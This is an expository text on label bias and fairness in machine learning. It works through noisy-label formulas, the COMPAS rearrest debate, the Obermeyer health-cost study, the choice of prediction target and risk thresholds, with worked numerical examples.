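Label bias occurs when the recorded labels are wrong more often in one group than in another. This differs from the case of a rejected loan applicant, who has no repayment label.

### What the model learns instead of the true risk

Suppose everyone in group $a$ with certain features has the same true risk $p$ of a disease. Doctors record an ill person as healthy with probability $\beta_a$ and a healthy person as ill with probability $\alpha_a$. A positive label can then come from a case that doctors caught or from a healthy person they misdiagnosed. The best model's score is the total share of positive labels, which *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives in the same way:

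$$(1-\beta_a)\,p + \alpha_a(1-p)$$

Suppose a patient in group A and a patient in group B each have a true risk $p$ of 50%, and doctors never diagnose a healthy person as ill, so $\alpha$ is 0. If doctors miss 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B, the model gives the first patient a score of 45% and the second a score of 30%. A hospital that treats everyone with a score above 40% would treat only the patient in group A, although both are equally likely to be ill. To reach a score of 40%, a patient needs a true risk of about 44% in group A and 67% in group B.

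*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that the formula can also be written as $(1-\alpha_a-\beta_a)\,p + \alpha_a$, which is the true risk scaled and shifted. If $\alpha_a + \beta_a$ is less than 1, people in the same group are still ranked correctly by risk, and the harm comes from comparing people across groups or using a fixed threshold. But if doctors miss some kinds of patient within a group more often than others, the ranking within the group can be wrong too.

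As in the hiring example, more data of the same kind would not help. With 100 patients from group B, the 95% confidence interval around the score of 30% runs from about 21% to 39%. With 10,000 patients, it narrows to about 29% to 31%, but the score is still 20 points too low. A test on held-back records would not reveal the error either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which a model stayed calibrated against the biased label however large the bias became.

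Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared label bias with scarcity by damaging the training data of seven public datasets. On the Adult census data, a model trained on the undamaged data correctly identified a share of high-earning men that was 8 percentage points larger than the share of high-earning women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap to 9 points. Keeping all the women but relabelling 20% of the high-earning ones as low earners raised it to 21 points.

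In six of eight comparisons, leaving a group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positive labels flipped. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving a group out. But it suggests that adding badly labelled examples of a group may not help its members.

### Why it matters whether a model can tell groups apart

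A model can only treat two groups differently if its features contain some information about who belongs to which. Without that information, it learns the average of the two groups' labels. If the true risk is the same in both groups and $\alpha$ is 0, the score for someone with features $x$ is

$$p\Big(1-\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\beta_a\Big)$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a person with those features belongs to group $a$. In the example above, this gives the following scores:

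| What the features reveal about group | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 30% |
| Nothing, and the groups are equal in size | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Nothing, and group B is a tenth of patients | 43.5% | 43.5% |

If a model cannot identify the members of group B and the group is small, it gives them almost the same scores as it would if their labels were as good as group A's. If the group is large, its faulty labels lower the scores of people in both groups.

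In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well networks could identify patients' groups from medical images. AUROC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify age and race from chest X-rays, with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

The researchers then relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained models to detect disease. When the AUROC for identifying a patient's group was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. As it rose above 0.9, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell further, while the other group's was mostly unaffected. Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in other data. On the COMPAS data, where the other features predict race only weakly (AUROC 0.69), even flipping every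 positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap.

Deleting the obvious signs of group membership may not be enough. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added an average of $b$ points to men's scores and subtracted $b$ from women's. To measure a model's bias, they changed the signs of gender in each application and recorded how far its predicted score moved. They prove that the bias a model inherits from the labels is

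$$2b \times (\text{change in the probability that the applicant is male})$$

The probability is the one implied by the model's features. For numerical representations of the full application texts, the change was 0.91, so a $b$ of 1 point would produce a bias of about 1.8 points. Most applicants scored between 10 and 17. When $b$ was 2.5 and the programme admitted the top 20%, almost none of those admitted were women. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, a model could still identify applicants' gender with an AUROC of 0.81.

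### Biased labels as a yardstick

Developers also use labels to choose a threshold and to check for differences in error between groups, so label bias can do harm after training. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images by three makes of scanner, which a network could tell apart perfectly. For one make at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of patients in the second-densest category as not dense.

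When they biased the labels for a make with only 2.7% of the images, the share of its dense images that the model found fell from 92% to 75%, and the other makes' results barely changed. When they did the same to the make with 89% of the images, the result depended on how they set the threshold, which was meant to flag 10% of the images labelled as not dense. The model found 90% of that make's dense images when the labels used to set the threshold were correct, but only 52% when they were biased. With biased labels, many correct detections counted as false alarms, so keeping false alarms at 10% required a much higher threshold. Most of the damage therefore came from setting the threshold on biased labels, and a modest set of correct labels might have prevented it.

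Biased labels can also hide a growing gap between groups. In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour, and the label is a hand-drawn outline. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the outlines for some of the women in a set of 30,000 photographs of faces. They scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the label by the total area the two covered.

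When the share of women's outlines that were too small rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against those outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original ones. The model had probably learned to draw smaller outlines for women, which agreed better with the faulty labels. A developer who had only the faulty labels would think the model was becoming fairer. For the same reason, forcing a model to have equal error rates on biased labels can make it less fair, as *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows.

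### Arrest as a proxy for offending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and other critics of the study replied that the scores passed different tests of fairness, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) recounts. The scores were calibrated, and police later rearrested similar shares of the Black and White defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk.

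Both sides measured reoffending by rearrest, but not every crime leads to an arrest. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how hidden reoffending could change the error rates. In round numbers, police rearrested 39 of every 100 White defendants. Suppose another 12 reoffended without being caught, which would make the White reoffending rate about equal to the Black rearrest rate. The results depend on how COMPAS had rated those 12 people:

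| Hidden White reoffenders | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 39 (49%) | 14 of 61 (23%) |
| 12, all rated low risk | 31 of 51 (61%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| 12, half rated high risk | 25 of 51 (49%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 12, all rated high risk | 19 of 51 (37%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |

Black defendants had a lower false negative rate than White defendants and a higher false positive rate. Each of the last three rows therefore widens at least one of the two gaps, and Fogliato and colleagues prove that hidden White reoffending cannot narrow both. So even if the two groups reoffend equally often, the disparities ProPublica found would not disappear. This calculation assumes that police arrested no one wrongfully and caught every Black reoffender.

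Whether arrest records miss more White offenders depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

The pattern is different for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by White offenders and 19% of those by Black offenders. For simple assault, the figures were 57% and 43%. For rape, they were nearly equal, at 27% and 25%.

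Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of recorded simple assault offenders were Black, and 26% of these offences led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of offences led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A model trained on arrests from both areas would tend to underestimate risk in Memphis relative to Nashville.

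Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, and that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Defenders of arrest data reply that the racial mix of violent offenders described in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crimes. This is evidence against a large national distortion for violent crime, but it does not rule out the local differences described above or cover drug offences. Police records cannot settle the question either, because victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to police in 2019. A label that counts any rearrest combines offences for which the bias may run in opposite directions.

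### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available feature, because more information usually improves predictions of the label. With a biased label, it may make predictions of the true outcome worse. Here is an invented example with two districts. Each has 100 people who commit a crime every year and 100 who have a 50% chance of committing one in any year. Police arrest 80% of offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The table follows the people who were not arrested in the first year:

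| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested in year one | 80 | 140 |
| Commit a crime in year two | 50 (63%) | 100 (71%) |
| Arrested in year two | 40 (50%) | 40 (29%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch most offenders. So among people with clean records, those in the heavily policed district are less likely to offend but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests would wrongly rank them as higher risk because of their district.

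Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a general condition for leaving a feature out. Consider people who are alike in all the other features. Let $V$ be the variance that the extra feature adds to their predictions, and let $C$ be the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, with both averaged over the population. Adding the feature changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

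$$V - 2C$$

If the label is the true outcome, $C$ equals $V$, so an informative feature always reduces the error. If $C$ is zero or negative, the feature increases the error. For a single feature with a linear effect, this happens when the feature is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

The researchers tested this with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who reoffended, they simulated offending under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted this simulated offending better if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others with the same age and arrest record. If they offended sufficiently more, the model with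 the extra feature was better. Which model is better therefore depends on an assumption about offending that the experiment did not test.

Their health care example includes a measure of the true outcome. The models predicted patients' future medical costs, a common proxy for need, to choose patients for extra care. A model with 128 features describing current health selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, than a model that also used demographics and past costs. Both results held for every programme size tested. Chronic diseases are a more direct measure of need than costs, although they too are recorded only if a doctor diagnoses them.

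Isley and colleagues applied the same idea to admissions. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. A model that used only these measures predicted the biased labels less accurately than one that used the full texts, but predicted the original scores more accurately. The quality of the admitted class still fell when the simulated bias favoured applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, because the list included those subjects.

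Leaving out relevant features can also cause bias. Before Isley and colleagues added any bias to the labels, the full-text model favoured women by about 0.6 points, possibly because gender stood in for relevant facts that the model's features did not capture. They suggest that missing features, rather than prejudiced hiring records, could explain why Amazon's tool marked down the word "women's".

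### Faulty features

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen level in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin, so it can miss dangerously low oxygen levels. This is measurement bias in a feature. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) distinguishes it from label bias because the recorded outcome still depends on the feature's true value, here the patient's real oxygen level.

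Suppose patients with a true oxygen level of 93% have a 10% risk of dying, and patients with a level of 90% have a 30% risk. The device is accurate for most patients but reads three points too high for some patients with darker skin. If these patients make up a fifth of everyone with a reading of 93%, a model that uses only the reading predicts a 14% risk for the whole group. This is slightly too high for most patients and less than half the true risk for the rest.

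If the deaths are recorded correctly, a model with information about which patients' readings are too high can learn the correct risks of 10% and 30%. With biased labels, the same information would let it reproduce the bias in full. In practice, the device's error varies from person to person, so information about skin colour would allow only a partial correction.

A faulty feature can also produce a faulty label. If doctors use the oximeter to decide who needs extra oxygen, and a model learns to predict their decisions, patients whose readings are too high will seem to need less treatment than they do. The feature and the label will then agree, and nothing in those records will show that both are wrong.

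### Using measurements that do not share the bias

Researchers can estimate the error by using another measure of the true outcome that the same bias does not affect. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this and applies it to records of disaster losses. US counties differ in how well they can survey damage, so their reported losses may differ even after equally destructive storms. Sensor readings do not depend on a county's ability to survey damage.

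The method first uses the sensors to estimate how severe each event was. It then identifies differences in reported losses that severity does not explain and uses them to infer which reports are biased. Finally, it compares those reports with apparently unbiased reports of similar events. For example, if sensors indicate equally severe damage in two counties, but one reports losses of $10 million and the other $6 million, the method may attribute the $4 million difference to reporting.

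This works only if the sensors capture everything that affects the true loss. If the second county had fewer buildings in the storm's path, and the model did not take this into account, the method would wrongly change an accurate report. The comparison also needs some unbiased reports. If every county underreported its losses by the same amount, the reports would agree and the method would not correct any of them.

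## How does the choice of what to predict change who is harmed?

Whether a dataset is biased can depend on what it is used to predict. Hospital bills are a good record of what treatment cost, so a finance department could safely use them to predict next year's spending. But if some patients get less treatment than others for the same condition, their bills make them look less ill than they are, and a doctor who used the bills to find the sickest patients would overlook some of them.

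Changing the label changes which measurement errors matter, how far apart the groups' base rates are, and how well the features predict the outcome in each group. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) lists these effects along with selection bias, because some outcomes go unrecorded more often in one group than in another. A feature's usefulness also depends on the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that information about a neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

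### One hospital, three labels

Suppose a hospital has complete and accurate records of 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 30% have a chronic illness, which a laboratory test confirms. Treating it costs 10,000 dollars a year per patient in group A and 6,000 in group B, whose members live further from the hospital and see fewer specialists. Healthy patients cost nothing. During the year, 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B miss an appointment, and within each group the rate is the same for ill and healthy patients.

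The features reveal who is ill and where each patient lives, which is enough to identify the group. The hospital trains a model on one of three labels, ranks all 2,000 patients and selects the first 300, breaking ties at random:

| Label | Average in group A | Average in group B | First 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 3,000 dollars | 1,800 dollars | 300 ill patients from group A |
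| Laboratory-confirmed illness | 30% | 30% | About 150 ill patients from each group |
| Missed appointment | 10% | 20% | 300 patients from group B, about 90 of them ill |

Each model predicts its own label as well as the features allow. But if the 300 places are in a programme for the chronically ill, the cost model excludes every ill patient in group B. The missed-appointment model ranks group B first, which could help or harm its members, depending on whether the hospital offers them transport or double-books their slots.

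If cost rose in proportion to the severity of illness within each group, a patient in group B would have to be 1.67 times as ill as a patient in group A to get the same predicted cost.

How the hospital codes the label also matters. A label for whether a patient cost more than 5,000 dollars identifies the ill patients in both groups perfectly. If the cut-off is 8,000 dollars, nobody in group B has a positive label.

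### Ranking patients by cost or by illness

Many US health systems use commercial models to choose patients for care-management programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the scores that one widely used tool gave to 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The tool was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost from the previous year's insurance claims, and its inputs did not include race.

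The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes readings than White patients with the same score, so the gap in health did not depend only on which conditions doctors had diagnosed.

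Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had medical costs 1,801 dollars lower per year than white patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

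Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the people above the threshold for automatic selection, so the tool might have seemed to favour them. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and their health would have justified selecting more of them than the tool did.

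To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and on the same patients, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and another predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
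|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. The share of Black patients in the top group, however, was nearly twice as high when the label was chronic conditions as when it was total cost. A developer who looked only at accuracy might think the choice of label was unimportant.

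The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that used the commercial tool's original scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody could have known in advance. The 46.5% is therefore the share needed to close the health gap at the threshold, and it is much higher than the 26.7% that a real model achieved with a better label.

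Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost and health, keeping the same features and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

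It is unclear how many developers have changed their labels since then. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF. That November, Runquist warned in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were adopting the governance needed to detect inequity.

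### When several labels are reasonable

Obermeyer and colleagues do not argue that only one label is correct. Care-management programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost. They prevent these crises by managing chronic conditions, which is a reason to predict those conditions. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

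Lenders and employers also have to choose what to predict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. An employer hiring salespeople could predict their sales, how well they work with colleagues or whether customers enjoy dealing with them.

To measure how much the choice of what to predict matters, Watson-Daniels and colleagues built on research into "predictive multiplicity", which occurs when many models can predict the same label almost equally well but rank individuals differently. If a programme has a fixed number of places, some people will get a place under one model but not another. The researchers developed ways to count those people, then extended the comparison to models that predict different labels or combinations of labels.

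They applied this method to the synthetic version of the health care records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Choosing a different label could change considerably more selections than choosing a different, nearly equally accurate model of the same label. In cases like this, developers may be able to reduce disparities more by reconsidering the label than by looking for another model of the same label. However, they could also use this flexibility to choose a label because it gives convenient results.

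### Five labels from one census survey

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, turned the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, into five prediction tasks. They selected a different population and set of features for each task, but all the records came from the same survey. The table compares the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer with that of a model that combines many small decision trees, using national data from 2018:

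| Label | People included | Always guessing the common answer | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | Workers over 16 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Has public health insurance | Under 65, with income below 30,000 dollars | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

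The features predict employment well but not who has moved house. When features are this weak, a model may make the same prediction for nearly everyone, so its selection rates would be similar for every group even if the groups' true rates differed.

The gaps between groups also depend on what the model predicts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* compared selection rates between racial groups in California and found that the gap for employment was small compared with those for the other census tasks tested. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), a model of Californian incomes was 82.2% accurate, but the share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 35 percentage points between the racial or ethnic groups with the highest and lowest shares, even though race was not among its features. Three other standard models had gaps of 32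 to 36 points, so changing the type of model made little difference. A developer who tested only the employment task could wrongly conclude that the data posed little risk of unequal predictions.

Results for the same label also varied by state. When Ding and colleagues adjusted income models to give racial groups equal selection rates, accuracy fell by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model adjusted in one state did not necessarily have equal selection rates in another. Results varied less over time. When they trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly but the gap in selection rates hardly changed.

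Researchers still use all five tasks to compare methods, as in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). A result on one task is weak evidence about the others. Ding and colleagues warn against using these benchmarks alone to draw conclusions about inequality in society.

### Where to draw the line

Many labels turn a quantity into a yes or no. Ding and colleagues found that the $50,000 income threshold in the older Adult dataset exceeded the 1994 incomes of 76% of people in the United States, 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

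This threshold can make a model seem unusually accurate for disadvantaged groups. A simple model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. But a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for about 89% of them. A model can therefore be highly accurate for women and still miss many of those who earn more than the threshold, as Chen and colleagues' model did.

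Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from the original survey, with exact incomes, and tried income thresholds from 6,000 to about 70,000 dollars. Accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially with the threshold. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near 25,000 dollars, close to the median income, than near 50,000.

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, a study of how anonymising data affects fairness. They set the income threshold at every tenth percentile, using both Adult and the newer census data. Differences between groups in selection rates and in the share of high earners the model identified tended to be largest when the threshold was near the median, and were smaller below the 30th percentile and above the 70th. Arcolezi and colleagues therefore advise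 developers not to split an outcome at its median.

That advice may reduce a measured gap without making anyone better off. Suppose incomes in two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the threshold is midway between the averages, 60% of the richer group and 40% of the poorer group are above it. If it is one and a half standard deviations higher, the shares are 10.6% and 4.0%. The higher threshold looks fairer if we measure the difference between the shares, which falls from about 20 percentage points to less than 7, but the ratio of the richer group's share to the poorer group's rises from 1.5 to 2.6.

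Dividing people into only two classes can also hide differences within a class. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) split the Adult dataset into high earners, low earners with more education and low earners with less education, then measured the gap between women and men for each class. The gap varied so much between classes that testing a single yes-or-no label could hide or exaggerate a disparity.

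The meaning of a fixed threshold can also change over time. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on 49,531 records from 1994 with one trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018. About a quarter of people in the older data earned more than 50,000 dollars, compared with more than a third in the newer data. The older model correctly identified 58.0% of White people and 46.5% of Black people above that threshold, a gap of 11.5 points. The newer model identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. A larger and newer dataset therefore does not necessarily reduce a gap, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because the share of people above the threshold also changed.

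### How different base rates force a gap in errors

A label also determines each group's base rate, which limits how similar the groups' error rates can be. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. Suppose a model has a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people. The only difference between the groups is how common the outcome is:

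| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 210 | 350 |
| Everyone flagged by the model | 300 | 500 |
| People wrongly flagged | 90 | 150 |
| People without the outcome | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 13% | 30% |

In both groups, the model finds 70% of the people with the outcome, and 70% of those it flags have it. But the second group has more false alarms, and fewer people without the outcome among whom to count them. In general, for a group with base rate $p$, the false positive rate (FPR) is

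$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, so are the last two factors, and the false positive rates can differ only because of $p/(1-p)$. Therefore, if base rates differ, a model that finds at least some true cases cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Ding and colleagues describe this as a conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which is slightly too strong for decisions made at a single threshold. Suppose the model flags 350 people in the first group, 210 of them correctly, and 450 in the second, 350 of them correctly. The false negative rate is then 30% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups. The scores can still be calibrated, for example if everyone flagged scores 60% in the first group and 78% in the second. But the groups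 cannot have the same PPV, so a positive prediction is wrong more often in the first group than in the second.

The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. About 39% of White defendants and 51% of Black defendants were rearrested. At those rates, if the positive predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The difference in base rates can account for much of the nearly twofold gap that ProPublica found, but it does not show that rearrest was a fair label.

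The choice of label also affects the false positive rate, because different outcomes have different base rates. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 45% of people in the cleaned COMPAS data reoffended within two years, while about 16% in a smaller related dataset committed a violent offence. If a model had a positive predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for both outcomes, its false positive rates would be 25% and 6%. In practice, a model may not predict both outcomes equally well, and changing the label would also change the measurement errors.

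In the invented hospital, the base rate of illness is 30% in both groups, so a model with the same PPV and false negative rate in each group must also have the same false positive rate. For missed appointments, the base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. If the PPV is 70% and the false negative rate is 30% in both groups, the false positive rate is 3.3% in group A and 7.5% in group B. For the same patients, the formula therefore requires unequal false positive rates when the model predicts missed appointments but not when it predicts illness.

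Label bias can make two groups' base rates look equal in the records when the true rates differ. Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B are really ill, but doctors miss 40% of the cases in group B. The records then show that 30% of each group is ill, and a model measured against them could have equal error rates in both groups. But for every 1,000 patients in group B, the records would list 200 ill people as healthy.

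## How does the use made of a prediction change the harm?

The same faulty score can do different harm depending on what someone does with it. A score that is too low may cause a patient to miss out on care but help a taxpayer avoid an audit. The harm can change even when the data, label and model stay the same and only the decision differs.

### When a risk is high enough to act

Suppose someone must decide whether to act on a person with risk $p$. Acting is a mistake if the person doesn't have the outcome, and this false alarm costs $c_{FP}$. Doing nothing is a mistake if the person does have it, and this miss costs $c_{FN}$. On average, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and doing nothing costs $p\,c_{FN}$, so acting is better when

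$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

*The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version of this rule, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for medical treatment. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply it to suspected ovarian cancer. They compare outcomes by the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe harm. For patients with cancer, they put this at 95% if doctors miss the disease and 15% if doctors treat it, so missing it adds 80 percentage points. An unnecessary operation adds 5. Surgeons should therefore operate when the risk of cancer is above 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

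At a 6% risk threshold, the model that Wynants and colleagues use finds 98% of cancers but also flags 39% of benign tumours. At a 50% threshold, which would be right if missing a cancer were as bad as flagging a benign tumour, it finds 76% of cancers and flags 10% of benign tumours. The right threshold depends on the decision, so one model may need several. For example, surgery typically calls for a higher threshold than a scan.

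Existing thresholds also imply a judgement about how benefits compare with harms. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, prescribing statins above a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease implies that the drugs help a person who would develop the disease about 12 times as much as they harm one who wouldn't.

### When a score understates the risk

The rule assumes that scores are calibrated. Suppose a model scores everyone in one group at only 70% of their true risk, and the threshold is 40%. Members of this group reach the threshold only when their true risk is at least 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

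A 40% threshold makes sense if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 57% threshold if it is only 0.75 times as bad. The decision-maker therefore unintentionally treats missing a case in this group as half as bad. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that, in general, a miscalibrated score and a wrong threshold are interchangeable.

Whether the stricter threshold hurts the group depends on the action. The table shows what happens to 100 people when the model understates or overstates their risk:

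| Action above a score of 40% | True risk 50%, score 35% | True risk 35%, score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care | 50 ill people get no help | 35 ill people get help, and 65 others get help they don't need |
| Fraud investigation | 50 people who committed fraud escape investigation, and 50 honest people avoid one | Investigators examine 65 honest people and 35 who committed fraud |

When a model understates risk for one group, the harm depends on how the score is used. If it is used to allocate care, ill patients in that group lose care. If an agency uses it to decide whom to investigate for fraud, honest people in the group are spared an investigation, and the agency bears the cost of the fraud it misses. Honest people in other groups are also worse off by comparison, because the agency investigates them at a lower true risk than people in the understated group.

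### Helping and punishing uses

We therefore can't tell which group an error gap harms until we know how the prediction will be used. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. If courts detained everyone with that rating, Black defendants would be more likely to be detained needlessly.

Long imagines using the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. The same gap would mean that more Black defendants received money not intended for them, and closing it would require a higher threshold for Black defendants. COMPAS had rated 47.7% of rearrested White defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of rearrested Black defendants, so rearrested White defendants would be more likely to miss out on the money.

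Long concludes that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. The example supports only the weaker claim that the rate has to be interpreted in light of the decision. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that depends on the type of action. For actions that help people, it recommends comparing groups' false negative rates and the share of unselected people who have the outcome. For punitive actions, it recommends comparing false positive rates and the share of selected people who do not have the outcome.

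*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office used rearrest predictions to help people. The model predicted who would have a new misdemeanour case or jail booking within six months, so that staff could prepare a plan for social services in advance. The plan took effect only if the person returned, so a false alarm wasted staff time but did the person little harm. Bookings are a skewed proxy for crime, but they were a more suitable label here because the office needed to know who would return, whether or not they had committed a crime.

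Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 (73%) returned within six months, compared with 4.4% of all 415,614 people considered. But 18,374 people returned in total, so a programme with 150 places had to miss more than 99% of them. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared the share of returning people in each group who would get a plan, and found that Hispanic people were under-represented. Equalising these shares would have reduced correct selections from 109 to about 106.

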